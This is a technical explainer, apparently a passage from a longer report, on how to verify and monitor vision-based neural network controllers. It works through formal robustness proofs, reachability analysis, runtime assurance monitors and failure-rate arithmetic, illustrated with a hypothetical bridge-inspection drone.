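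The less likely a faulty policy is to produce a sensible-looking map, the more such a map should reassure engineers. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the bridge drone relies on the wrong cue. If 90 per cent of sound policies and 70 per cent of faulty ones give sensible-looking maps, seeing one lowers that chance only to 8 per cent. Suppose instead that the drone passes an intervention test that 95 per cent of sound policies and only 5 per cent of faulty ones pass. The chance then falls to 0.6 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the Pong maps show that faulty policies can produce sensible-looking maps.

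Some researchers and regulators would give explanations more weight. *xSRL* (2024) has the subtitle "Safety as a Product of Explainability", and EASA's guidance includes objectives for explaining a model to its developers and to investigators. The best argument for this view is that tests cover only conditions somebody thought to include, and a policy can pass all of them for a bad reason. Knowing *why* it passed gives some reason to expect it to cope with a bridge that was not in the tests, which a count of clean flights cannot do. Engineers likewise trust a beam partly because they understand why it holds, not only because earlier beams have held. On this view, a developer deserves credit for understanding the policy even if that understanding never changes a test result.

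This is persuasive if the understanding is real. But the three user studies in *xSRL*, with 270 participants, were designed to measure people's trust in the explanations, and the Ms. Pacman study found that people's confidence does not always match their accuracy. An assessor could reasonably give credit for a record that lists each claim about the policy, the intervention that tested it and the result, including the claims that failed. Such a record would strengthen the argument that the drone has no unintended functions, where coverage and traceability are weakest. It would reduce the number of flights needed to show a rate of 1 in 10,000 only if the assessor also accepted the prior probabilities behind it.

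## Proving that the controller stays within safe limits

Test flights and inspection both leave some conditions unchecked. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many conditions, such as every starting distance between 5.0 and 5.2 m, if equations describe everything that affects the outcome. The camera is the hardest part of a camera-based controller to describe with equations.

Researchers prove statements about either the controller's neural network alone or the closed loop. For the hypothetical bridge drone, a proof about the network might show that it still chooses "away" if no pixel in a particular image changes by more than 2 per cent of the brightness range. A proof about the closed loop might show that the drone stays at least 2 m from the bridge for 20 seconds from every starting state in a specified set. Only the closed-loop statement resembles the drone's safety requirement,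 but the statement about the network is much easier to prove.

### Small changes to one picture

A network F is *locally robust* around a picture x₀ if

F(x) is in A for every picture x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ

Here A is the set of acceptable outputs, δ is the permitted change, and ‖x − x₀‖ measures how much x differs from x₀, for instance by the largest change in any pixel.

A tool can't run the network on every such picture, so it calculates with ranges. Suppose a pixel p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units in the first layer both copy it, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0. *Interval bound propagation* gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 because it tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit, not the fact that both copies came from the same pixel. *Linear relaxation* bounds each unit with formulas of the original pixels. Both copies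 have the formula p, so it calculates their difference as p − p = 0.

The formulas become approximate where the network replaces negative sums with zero, because a straight line cannot match the bend this creates at zero. If a sum z lies between −1 and 1, the tool can use 0 as a lower limit on the result and (z + 1)/2 as an upper limit. These limits include every output the network can produce, which makes the proof *sound*, but they also include some outputs it cannot produce, so the tool sometimes fails to prove a true statement.

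Limiting how much each pixel can change works better for modeling sensor noise than camera movement. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), Estornell, Jung and Everett point out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, so limits wide enough to allow for it would be too loose to prove anything.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced pixel limits with a learned description of the pictures. They trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a picture into eight numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from them. They then fed the decoder's output into a steering network and proved statements about the eight numbers instead of 5,120 pixels. For example, they proved that the network steers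 right for every combination of the eight numbers in the region that corresponds to right turns.

Both steering networks satisfied all five statements on clean images. When brightness could vary from 50 to 150 per cent of the original, one network, ResNet18, no longer satisfied two of the statements, including one about steering direction. Proofs over pixel limits took roughly seven to eleven times as long as proofs over the brightness range, although the two methods cover different sets of images.

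Parameshwaran and Wang built the regions from samples within two standard deviations of each group's mean, so the regions leave out unusual pictures. Under their formal definition, the group for right turns contains the pictures for which the network itself steers right. The proof therefore shows that the network also steers right for the decoded pictures between those in the group, but not that right is the correct direction.

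### From one picture to the closed loop

A locally robust policy can still be unsafe. For example, a policy that returns "towards" for every picture is perfectly robust but flies the hypothetical drone into the bridge. Less extreme policies can also fail. When the drone moves 10 cm, the edge of a pier may shift by one pixel, turning a pixel from bright sky to dark concrete. That change is far larger than 2 per cent, so a proof about the first picture does not apply to the second. Even a policy that picks the right move for every picture may fail if a gust pushes the drone faster than it can back away, and a proof about the network alone does not account for gusts. Conversely, a drone that recovers from single wrong moves can be safe without being locally robust.

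A closed-loop proof therefore has to include the motion and the camera:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(g(xₜ, e)))

The state xₜ contains physical quantities such as distance, speed and heading. The surroundings e include the light and the surface of the concrete. The camera g turns both into a picture, the policy π turns the picture into an action, and the dynamics f give the next state. Because the bridge drone's policy receives four frames, its state must also include where it was at the previous three steps. The statement to prove is

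d(xₜ) ≥ 2 for every x₀ in X₀, every e in E and every t from 0 to T

where d is the distance from the bridge, X₀ the set of starts, E the declared surroundings and T the number of steps, also called the *horizon*.

Of the three functions, engineers know only the policy exactly, because it consists of 676,915 numbers and a fixed sequence of calculations. They know f approximately from physics, but nobody has an equation for g that covers a real bridge under real lighting conditions.

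### How the bounds widen

Reachability analysis starts with a box of possible states. It bounds the pictures the camera could take from anywhere in that box, then the actions the policy could choose for those pictures, and then the states that could follow. These states form the next box, and the calculation repeats. If no box up to step T includes a distance below 2 m, the drone is safe through step T from any starting state in the first box, provided the equations are right.

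The hypothetical drone starts a 0.1 s step 5.0 to 5.2 m from a pier and approaches it at 0.4 to 0.6 m/s. By the end of the step, its distance from the pier is between 5.0 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 4.94 m and 5.2 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 5.16 m. The range of possible distances has grown from 20 to 22 cm.

This growth can be entirely artificial. Consider an invented variant of the drone whose policy sets the approach speed, in metres per second, to the distance minus 4.6. At 5.0 m it flies at 0.4 m/s and at 5.2 m it flies at 0.6 m/s, so the ranges are the same as before. But the interval calculation combined the *nearest* position with the *highest* speed, which never occur together. In reality the drone slows down and levels off at 4.6 m. The error compounds if the calculation repeats it at every step:

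| Steps | True range of distances | Range from interval calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00–5.20 m | 5.00–5.20 m |
| 1 | 4.96–5.14 m | 4.94–5.16 m |
| 10 | 4.74–4.81 m | 4.51–5.03 m |
| 20 | 4.65–4.67 m | 3.99–5.33 m |
| 35 | 4.61–4.62 m | 1.80–7.42 m |

After 3.5 seconds, the calculated range includes distances below 2 m, so the proof fails even though the drone never comes closer than 4.6 m.

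One remedy is to keep the link between speed and distance, as linear relaxation does. Substituting the formula for speed makes the next distance 0.9 times the current one plus 0.46 m, which gives the true range at every step. But with a camera in the loop, speed depends on distance through thousands of pixels, and the linear limits preserve only part of that link.

The other remedy is to split the first box and analyse the pieces separately. In the example, halving the box delays the failure by only seven steps. Splitting also takes much more computation when there are more quantities to split, since halving a box along each of four dimensions produces 16 boxes.

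### Models that stand in for the camera

These calculations require an image model, which is a computable substitute for g. Estornell and colleagues build theirs from geometry. They divide the scene into objects, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, and give each object a mask that marks its pixels. The state determines how far each object rotates or shifts. Their program computes linear upper and lower bounds for each object's pixels, combines the objects into one picture, and passes the bounds through the policy and the dynamics.

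The same idea can bound the brightness of one pixel in the bridge drone's picture. Suppose the pier has a brightness of 0.2 and the sky 0.8, and the pier covers between 30 and 50 per cent of the pixel as the drone's position varies. The pixel's brightness is then between 0.50 and 0.62. These limits are reliable if the scene is a flat grey pier in front of a uniform sky. Stains, shadows and wet concrete would each need their own rule, so geometric models work best in simple scenes. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real use would require further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

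Some verifiers avoid analyzing images by putting a limit on the perception error. If a network estimates distance and is never wrong by more than 0.3 m, the analysis can replace both the camera and the network with "true distance plus or minus 0.3 m". This suits a drone that uses ordinary code to choose its moves from the estimate, but not a policy that maps pixels directly to moves, because that policy produces no estimate whose error can be measured. The 0.3 m limit also has to come from tests, which may have missed the image with the largest error.

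Where geometry is too crude to model the images, a network can learn to generate them. Katz and colleagues did this in 2021 for the taxiing images discussed earlier, using a conditional generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator receives the aircraft's position and heading, along with a *latent vector*, a few random numbers that account for details the position does not determine, such as marks on the runway. Connecting the generator to the controller forms a single network from state to action, which existing tools can analyse.

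The range of the latent vector is hard to choose because its numbers have no physical meaning. A wide range includes images that no camera would take, and a narrow one may leave out real ones. To avoid this problem, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li et al., 2025) removes the latent vector. Its image model receives only physical quantities, such as the position of a cart and the angle of the pole it balances.

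They trained the model to minimise

reconstruction error + λ · (difference between the controller's actions)²

The first term gives more weight to pixels that matter to the controller. The program finds these pixels with a form of perturbation saliency that blanks out small patches instead of blurring them. The second term compares what the controller does with the generated picture and with the real one, since errors that never affect the action do no harm in the closed loop. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the generated pictures were slightly more accurate without the second term, but the car's path differed from the true one by 3.05 per cent of the range of possible states, compared with 0.07 per cent when the term was included.

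Removing the latent vector also tightened the proofs. For the pole, the calculated range of robustness values was 69 times narrower than with a generative adversarial network. The image model and the controller together caused most of the remaining looseness, on average 67 to 78 per cent depending on the task, and the dynamics caused the rest.

Geng and colleagues split the starting set into boxes and computed lower and upper bounds on the robustness value for each. A lower bound of at least zero proves that every start in the box is safe, and an upper bound below zero proves that every start leads to a violation. Any other box remains undecided. If it contains both safe and unsafe starts, the program cuts it along the predicted boundary between them. Otherwise, its starts are all safe or all unsafe, but the bounds are too loose to prove which.

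For loose boxes, the program tries a cut along each dimension and simulates one run from the centre of each half. It chooses the dimension for which the controller's actions in the two runs differ most:

S = Σₜ |π(ĝ(xₜ)) − π(ĝ(yₜ))|

where ĝ is the image model and x and y are the two runs. This rule finds dimensions that are easy to overlook. The cart's speed does not appear in a single picture and hardly affects whether the pole is upright now, but it changes every later picture. A rule that cut only along the dimension that most affected the robustness value left 63 per cent of the pole's starting set undecided after 800 seconds. The action-based rule left 8 per cent.

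The choice of bounding method also mattered. Interval bound propagation took about a tenth of a second per box but was inconclusive on every box for two of the four tasks. Linear relaxation took one to two seconds per box. Two tighter methods took about one to 15 minutes per box, which is too slow when a proof needs thousands of boxes.

### Proving most starts safe

Covering a whole starting set may be too expensive for a camera-based controller. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, instead draw random starts from the conditions of use and run a reachability analysis from each. They keep a latent vector in the image model and cover its entire range at every step. The guarantee is *semi-probabilistic* because it is statistical for the starts and worst-case for the modelled surroundings. If V of N starts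 are provably safe, then with confidence 1 − δ

P(safe) ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

They used 2,000 starts and 95 per cent confidence, which makes the subtracted term 3.0 percentage points. If 1,900 starts have a proof, at least 92 per cent of all starts are safe. If all 2,000 do, the lower bound is 97 per cent, which still allows 300 unsafe starts in 10,000, while the bridge drone's target allows only one. The zero-failure bound used earlier for test flights is much tighter when every start has a proof, but meeting the drone's target would still take 29,956 starts, all with proofs.

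Proving that the controller stays safe from a given starting state is stronger evidence than a test flight of the same length with no violations, because the proof covers every sequence of light and glare that the image model can produce, not just the one encountered in flight. However, the method counts a starting state as unsafe whenever the bounds are too loose to decide, so it may reject some states that are safe.

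Ma and colleagues applied this to a simulated taxiing aircraft, a simulated drone, and lane following, both in a simulator and with a physical model car. For the vehicles, safety meant staying in the lane. For the drone, the safety properties they list are an altitude between 0.2 and 15 m and roll and pitch angles of at most 1.2 radians (69 degrees). The drone had to fly past an obstacle, but the list does not include avoiding a collision with it, which is the property an inspection drone would need most.

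### How far the proofs reach

| Study | Controllers | Pictures | Horizon | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameshwaran and Wang | Two steering networks, trained on a simulator's autopilot | 80 × 64, grey | Single pictures | Under 1 second per statement on clean images | Steering stays in the stated range for every picture decoded from a region |
| Estornell and colleagues | Cart and pole, pendulum, two-armed pendulum; reinforcement learning | Up to 100 × 100, colour | Several steps | 4 to 26 seconds to bound a picture of the largest size | Boxes that contain all reachable states, without a safety verdict |
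| Ma and colleagues | Taxiing and lane following, trained by imitation; drone, reinforcement learning | 8 × 16 for vehicles, 64 × 64 for the drone, grey | Varied, with a separate bound for each length | None given | A lower limit on the share of safe starts |
| Geng and colleagues | Cart and pole, hill climb, pendulum, braking car; reinforcement learning | 96 × 96, grey | 20 steps | 400 or 800 seconds per starting set | 44 to 99 per cent of the starting set decided |

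The percentages in the last row include starts that the analysis proved unsafe, so they are not shares of safe starts. The braking car, which must stop behind a stationary vehicle, has the lowest percentage and is the closest of the four to a real driving task.

Estornell and colleagues and Geng and colleagues used reinforcement learning for all their controllers, while Ma and colleagues used it only for the drone. The training method does not change the verifier's calculation, which uses only the finished weights, but it can affect how tight the bounds are. Estornell and colleagues got looser bounds with larger images and could not tell whether the images or the policies were the cause. Each image size needed its own policy, and some policies may have learned more erratic behaviour.

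These controllers are also small. The ones Geng and colleagues tested have about 37,000 weights, based on their published layer sizes, while the invented bridge drone's network has 676,915. Twenty steps cover 0.4 seconds for the pole and 2 seconds for the braking car, but one flight of the drone has 6,000 steps. Because the bounds widen at every step, nobody could extend them from 20 steps to 6,000.

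A proof doesn't need to count steps if every state in a set leads to a state in the same set. In the invented variant that levels off at 4.6 m, every distance between 4.6 and 5.2 m leads to a distance between 4.6 and 5.14 m. A drone that starts between 4.6 and 5.2 m therefore never leaves that range, and calculating one step is enough to prove it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to certify a controller for an unlimited time. The test still needs tight bounds. The interval calculation would put the nearest next distance at 4.54 m, which is outside the set, so the proof would fail. For a real inspection flight, the set would also have to include every position along the bridge and every gust.

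### Whether the model covers the real camera

Each of these proofs applies to a real machine only if the image model covers what its camera will see. Ma and colleagues state the condition precisely. For every state s and all surroundings e, there must be a latent vector z for which

‖g(s, e) − G(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

where g is the real camera, G the generator and ε the permitted error. If this holds and the verifier also allows for errors up to ε, the calculated sets contain every state that the real machine can reach, provided that the dynamics are right too.

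They checked the condition by searching for the best z for each picture in a test set. The average error fell quickly as they lengthened the latent vector, which supports their choice of model, but the condition applies to the error on the worst picture. If 999 pictures have an error of 0.01 and one has an error of 0.5, the average is only about 0.0105. That one picture could show the white pier described earlier. If every bridge in the generator's training data was dark, there may be no z that produces a white one, and the hypothetical drone could hit the pier without contradicting any step of the proof.

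Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the loop that includes the image model. Their model has no input for the surroundings, so it produces exactly one image for each position, and a proof for morning light does not apply in the afternoon. A developer could add inputs with a physical meaning, such as the height of the sun, and let them vary over the range in the declared domain. Unlike a latent vector, the sun's height has limits that an operator can check. But each new input adds a dimension to split, and verifying the pole, with only four dimensions, already took the full 800 seconds and left part of the starting set undecided.

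Developers can seldom guarantee that a model covers every picture, but they may be able to limit how often it does not. This changes the claim from "never" to "rarely". For one flight,

P(breach) ≤ P(start without a proof) + P(at least one picture outside the model)

The second probability applies to the whole flight, not to a single picture. To meet the drone's target of 1 in 10,000, the developer could allow 0.5 in 10,000 for each of the two probabilities. To support the second figure with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need about 60,000 real flights in which the model covered every picture. The simulation gap requires the same number, so the proof does not reduce the number of real flights needed.

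A practical advantage of the proof is that a pilot can fly while the camera collects the pictures, as in shadow mode, provided that the pilot visits the states that the policy would. The developer may also be able to reuse the pictures after retraining the policy. Geng and colleagues, though, fit their image model to the responses of one controller, so their method would require retraining that model too.

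For future work, Geng and colleagues suggest another way to make the connection, which is to bound how far the real path strays from the modelled one. For example, if the invented drone stays within 20 cm of its modelled path on at least 99 per cent of flights, a proof that the modelled drone keeps 2.2 m away shows that the real one keeps 2 m away on at least 99 per cent of flights. In their comparison, the braking car's paths with real and generated pictures differed by an average of 4.45 per cent of the range of states, but averages over 20 starts do not give such a bound.

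### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

A proof can fail even when the controller is safe, because the analysis may overestimate the set of states the system can reach. Kresse and colleagues note that some overestimation is unavoidable, since no algorithm can compute this set exactly for every system of a sufficiently general kind. Before changing the policy, a developer should split the boxes further or use a tighter method, and simulate flights from the starting states that remain undecided. If the simulator is accurate, a single simulated breach shows that the policy needs repair.

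Blocking the action just before a breach often comes too late to prevent it. A drone 2.1 m from a pier and closing at 1 m/s may breach its limit whatever it does next. Retraining can remove the fault but may create new ones. Kresse and colleagues instead use the failed analysis to find the decision that has to change.

The method works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each. When the analysis reaches an unsafe state, the program looks for another action at the step before. If none helps, it keeps going back one step at a time, looking for an action that leaves a safe path for two steps, then three, and so on. Different failures may call for different actions in the same cell, so the program has to find a set of changes that prevents them all. It then repeats the analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect. If the program gets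 back to the start without finding a safe alternative, it reports the result as unknown.

A proof shows that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe under the assumed dynamics. The procedure repaired controllers for three simulated tasks. It leaves the controller unchanged outside the repaired cells, so a simulated flight that never entered one of those cells would go exactly as before. A developer may therefore need to repeat only the flights that did enter one.

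The method does not transfer directly to the bridge drone. Its cells are ranges of physical states, and a policy that receives only pixels has no reliable way to tell which cell it is in. Ma and colleagues use verification during training instead. They add a penalty based on the verifier's own bounds:

(|upper bound| + |lower bound|) / (K − 1)

The method bounds a safety score, such as distance from the centre of the lane, over K steps. Training then favours policies that are easy to prove safe as well as good at the task. It concentrates on starting states that are hard to verify, and it gradually lengthens an initially short horizon. The bounds have to pass through the generator many times, so in an earlier version of the paper, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller network to imitate the generator and reduce the computation. Their method gave higher bounds on the share of safe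 starting states than three alternatives.

Sometimes the controller was safe and the world has changed, for instance because workers have put up scaffolding. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, deal with this using a *barrier certificate*, a function B that separates safe from unsafe states. It has to meet three conditions, for some constant λ between 0 and 1:

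- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- B(next state) ≤ λ · B(x) for every state that is not unsafe

A system that starts with B at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state. For the invented variant that levels off at 4.6 m, B = 4.5 − distance works with λ = 0.9. B is negative for starting distances between 5.0 and 5.2 m and positive for distances below 2 m. The third condition also holds, because the next value of B is 4.04 − 0.9 × distance, which is below the limit of 4.05 − 0.9 × distance.

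New scaffolding adds unsafe states where B may be negative, so the certificate no longer applies. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the new obstacle and leave the policy and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, they first try to repair only the certificate. If that fails, they adjust the policy and certificate together, and as a last resort they retrain the policy for the box alone. They also check that the drone cannot become unsafe by crossing into or out of the box.

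In tests on four simulated systems with five new obstacles, the repair succeeded every time and took tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch mostly failed. The repaired policies earned 16.2 per cent less reward than the originals. The policies take the physical state as input, not images, and the method relies on a separate perception system to locate the new obstacle. If that system places the obstacle half a metre too far away, the repaired certificate will not guarantee that the controller avoids the real one.

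## Monitors and fallback controllers in operation

A developer who cannot prove that a camera policy is safe can still limit what it does in flight. In *runtime assurance*, a monitor tracks the machine while the policy flies it, and a switch gives control to a simpler fallback controller before the policy can cause harm. The monitor, switch and fallback can all be ordinary code, which engineers can trace and test like the laser program described earlier.

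Engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, where a complex controller normally flies the aircraft and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do the policy's job. The bridge drone's fallback, for example, only has to stop the drone and hold it still.

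The main standard for drones is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM. The first edition came out in 2017, and ASTM still lists the 2021 edition in its 2026 volume. The standard calls the untrusted part the *complex function*, which can be a neural network, an off-the-shelf autopilot or a person. In one of its examples, the collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, the complex function is the pilot, and the system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

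### When the drone has to brake

F3269 separates the limit that the machine must never cross from an earlier trigger threshold. For the bridge drone the limit is 2 m, and the trigger has to leave enough room to stop. Suppose the invented drone carries a laser rangefinder that works independently of the camera. The monitor must then act when the measured distance falls to

d = 2 + v·τ + v² / (2a) + ε

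Here v is the speed towards the bridge, τ the delay between a reading and the start of braking, a the deceleration and ε the largest measurement error. With v = 1 m/s, τ = 0.2 s, a = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.05 m, the drone covers 0.20 m before it brakes and 0.25 m while braking. The trigger is therefore 2.5 m, which matches the allowance in the laser program.

If a gust from behind halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², braking takes 0.5 m and the drone may stop only 1.75 m from the bridge. The developer therefore has to base the calculation on the weakest braking possible anywhere in the declared domain.

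A shorter trigger distance at lower speeds would let the drone inspect from closer, but the formula would need to account for the policy still accelerating the drone towards the pier during the 0.2 s delay. At 0.5 m/s, the uncorrected formula gives 2.21 m. If the drone accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay, it may reach 0.9 m/s before it brakes, and the trigger distance has to be about 2.4 m.

F3269 also requires designers to work out the system's *coverage*, the conditions in which the monitor and the fallback both work. Suppose the rangefinder can miss thin cables, and engineers have shown that the fallback brakes properly only in wind below 6 m/s. If the declared domain allows cables and wind up to 8 m/s, the developer has to improve the equipment or narrow the domain.

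### Watching the distance, the image or the command

The rangefinder monitor checks the drone's physical state, which is what the safety requirement limits. It can do this in two ways, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls explicit and implicit monitoring. An explicit monitor applies a boundary that engineers computed beforehand, such as 2.5 m. An implicit monitor repeatedly calculates where the drone would come to rest if the fallback took over now, and switches before that point gets closer than 2 m. It can account for the current wind, but it needs a reliable braking model on board.

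An *out-of-distribution monitor* checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. For the bridge drone, it could compare the 256 outputs of the policy's last hidden layer with the sets recorded in training, and raise an alarm if no recorded set is similar. This might warn of a white pier while the drone is still 10 m away. But the monitor can also raise an alarm over a harmless unfamiliar image, or miss a dangerous mistake the policy makes on a familiar one. *GURU* (2026) adds that a network's estimates of its own uncertainty get worse when the data shift, which is when an independent check matters most.

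A *filter*, or *shield*, alters unsafe commands and lets the rest through. One common design uses a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and limits how fast h may shrink. Suppose a variant of the invented drone has a policy that outputs an approach speed u, and let h be the distance minus 2.5 m. The filter sends

u_safe = min(u, k·h)

With k = 1 per second, the fastest permitted approach at a distance of 3 m is 0.5 m/s. The filter reduces a command of 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s but leaves a command of 0.3 m/s unchanged. If the drone follows its commands exactly, it slows down smoothly and never crosses the 2.5 m boundary. A real drone lags behind its commands, so the boundary needs a margin for delay and braking.

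The original bridge drone has only three moves, so its filter can block "towards" but cannot make the move smaller. Either version needs a reliable distance measurement and a correct h, the function that defines the safe region. Some methods learn this function as a neural certificate. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) warns that enforcing such a certificate without verifying it does not guarantee correctness.

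### Letting the policy choose only proved actions

A developer can give the policy only safe commands to choose from, so that none need correcting. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) built a set of 81 conventional flight controllers for a simulated quadcopter. A reinforcement learning policy picks one every tenth of a second.

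Proving each controller stable by itself would not be enough. One controller might reduce the error in speed while briefly increasing the error in position, and another might do the reverse, so that badly timed switching made both errors grow. Tsai and colleagues therefore required one measure of error that works for all 81:

V(z) = zᵀPz

The vector z contains 14 errors, such as the difference between actual and planned position, and the matrix P sets how they combine into a single number, V. Every controller keeps V from rising past a fixed limit ρ, so a quadcopter that starts with V below ρ stays there whatever the policy chooses, even if it chooses at random during training. Because the quadcopter cannot leave the set of states with V ≤ ρ, the set is called *forward invariant*.

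A comparison policy was trained on 81 other controllers, each stable individually, for which the same calculation found no shared P. Both policies flew safely in every normal run. When sensor readings arrived 60 milliseconds late, the policy with the proved set flew safely in all 200 runs, while the other did so in 2 per cent. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no policy was safe. The proof assumes no delay, so the result at 60 milliseconds is supported only by testing.

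The learned choice of controller modestly reduced the average hovering error, from 13.3 mm with one fixed controller from the set to 10.9 mm. In a 2 m/s wind, however, the vehicle reached its destination on time in 82 per cent of runs with the learned choice and in all runs with the fixed controller.

The policy received measured physical quantities instead of images. A camera policy could in principle make the choice, since the proof holds however the choice is made, but the 81 controllers would still need position and speed from other sensors. The proof also limits only the deviation from a planned path. If that deviation can't exceed 0.3 m, the bridge drone's path has to stay at least 2.3 m from the structure, which requires an accurate map of the bridge, including any scaffolding.

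### A failure detector that uses the camera

Some failures are visible in the image before the distance becomes dangerous. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, trained a network to recognise them in the simulated taxiing task. They first computed the starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway, as in the 2022 work. For this they used a neural network instead of a grid, which let them include three times of day and two kinds of cloud. They then rendered 240,000 images and labelled each automatically by whether its state led to failure.

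These labels describe failures of the whole loop, which differ from errors in the network's position estimate. The aircraft recovered from large errors in some states, while small errors in others eventually took it off the runway. Three alternative detectors did worse because they looked only at the network. One of them flagged images on which five versions of the network disagreed, so it missed dangerous states in which all five confidently agreed on a wrong answer.

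The team set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration, aiming to catch 99.5 per cent of failure images. In evening light, which the training images did not include, the detector caught an average of 99.2 per cent across five runways, up from 98.0 per cent with an ordinary threshold. Its overall accuracy fell from 94.3 to 89.8 per cent because it raised more false alarms. On one runway that was not in the training data, more than a quarter of images set off a false alarm. The detector also often missed failures caused by yellow lines, because no training runway had any.

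The fallback slowed the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for every flagged image, until the images looked safe again or the aircraft stopped. This reduced the share of starting states that led off the runway from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent. The detector is a neural network like the controller, so it is no easier to certify by conventional means. Both also use the same camera, so glare can affect both.

Later work also combines runtime assurance with learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes RusTReach, which computes reachable states during operation to check a learned navigation policy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex architecture to perception and lets the learned and safety components cooperate instead of only switching between them.

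### Safety nets for networks with a known right answer

A *safety net* lists every input that a network gets wrong, together with the correct output. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built safety nets for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one advising pilots on turns and the other on climbs and descents. Each system has a large table that gives the correct advice for every combination of inputs. They trained networks to reproduce the tables, checked them on every entry and stored the mistakes with the correct advice. In operation, software checks the stored list first and uses the network only if the input is not there.

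The networks reproduced 99.65 per cent of the table for turning and 97.77 per cent of the table for climbing and descending. With corrections for the mistakes added, the combined output is correct for every entry, however poor the network is. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several EASA objectives by construction, including LM-04, because checking every input leaves no generalisation gap to estimate.

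The guarantee applies only at the table's grid points. Software rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point, and the 41 bearings that cover the full circle are about 9 degrees apart on average. In an earlier version, other researchers proved agreement over continuous regions, but for a more restricted set of situations.

The memory savings are also smaller than they first appear. Christensen and colleagues compare the turning system's 4.76 MiB and the climbing system's 222.83 MiB with at least 4 GiB for a table from a fuller system. But their own simplified tables have about 2.2 million and 36.5 million entries, so storing the right advice at one byte per entry would take only about 2 MiB and 35 MiB. They estimate that better storage would shrink the climbing system to 20 MiB. Networks may save more at full scale, where the tables are far larger.

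The method can't work for a policy that takes pixels as input, because nobody can list every possible image or supply the correct action for each. It could suit a small network elsewhere in the drone, such as one that replaces a large table of braking distances.

### Multiplying two failure rates

Suppose the hypothetical bridge drone's policy creates a hazard in 1 per cent of flights, meaning that the drone would break its 2 m limit if nothing intervened. If the monitor misses 1 per cent of these hazards and the fallback always works, then

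P(breach) = P(hazard) · P(miss | hazard) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

This equals the target. By the zero-failure bound, 299 flights without a hazard support the first rate with 95 per cent confidence, and 299 hazards without a miss by the monitor support the second. The developer needs 598 trials instead of 29,956 flights. However, each claim has a 5 per cent risk of error, so the two hold jointly with only about 90 per cent confidence. Raising the joint figure to 95 per cent takes 368 trials of each kind.

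Hazards are difficult to collect. The policy creates one per 100 flights, so waiting for 299 of them would take about 29,900 flights, which saves no flights. The tester has to stage them instead, for instance with a script that flies the drone towards piers, and the result is valid only if the staged hazards are as easy to detect as those the policy creates.

Suppose the monitor also uses a camera. Low sun occurs in 3 per cent of the staged trials and blinds the monitor in a third of those, while in other light it misses nothing. Its measured miss rate is 1 per cent. But low sun confuses the policy as well, and 90 per cent of the policy's own hazards arise then. The monitor therefore misses 30 per cent of the hazards that actually occur, and the breach rate is

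0.01 × 0.30 = 30 in 10,000

or thirty times the target, although both components performed as measured. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. It would be just as serious if both components failed because of a shared power supply or clock.

A monitor needs a different design from the controller it checks, because a second copy of the same network would make the same mistakes. *GURU* reports that in nuclear plants, the main concern about common-cause failure is software faults shared by identical copies, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* likewise recommends different algorithms or sensors. A laser rangefinder is therefore a better monitor for the bridge drone than a second camera, but the tester still has to stage hazards in low sun, because strong sunlight can interfere with some lasers too.

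The calculation also assumed that the fallback never fails. If the fallback fails in 1 per cent of the hazards that the monitor catches, the breach rate rises to about 2 in 10,000. The developer could return to the target by halving the share of flights with a hazard, or by halving both the monitor's miss rate and the fallback's failure rate. Improving only the monitor or only the fallback would meet the target only if that component never failed.

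### False alarms, switching and tasks without a safe stop

Every false alarm interrupts the inspection. The hypothetical drone's monitor makes 6,000 checks per flight, so limiting false alarms to one in ten flights means allowing at most one per 60,000 checks. Moving the trigger further out catches hazards earlier but interrupts more flights. With a 2.5 m trigger, the drone cannot inspect a gap between two piers that leaves it 4.8 m of free space in total, because one pier is always closer than 2.5 m.

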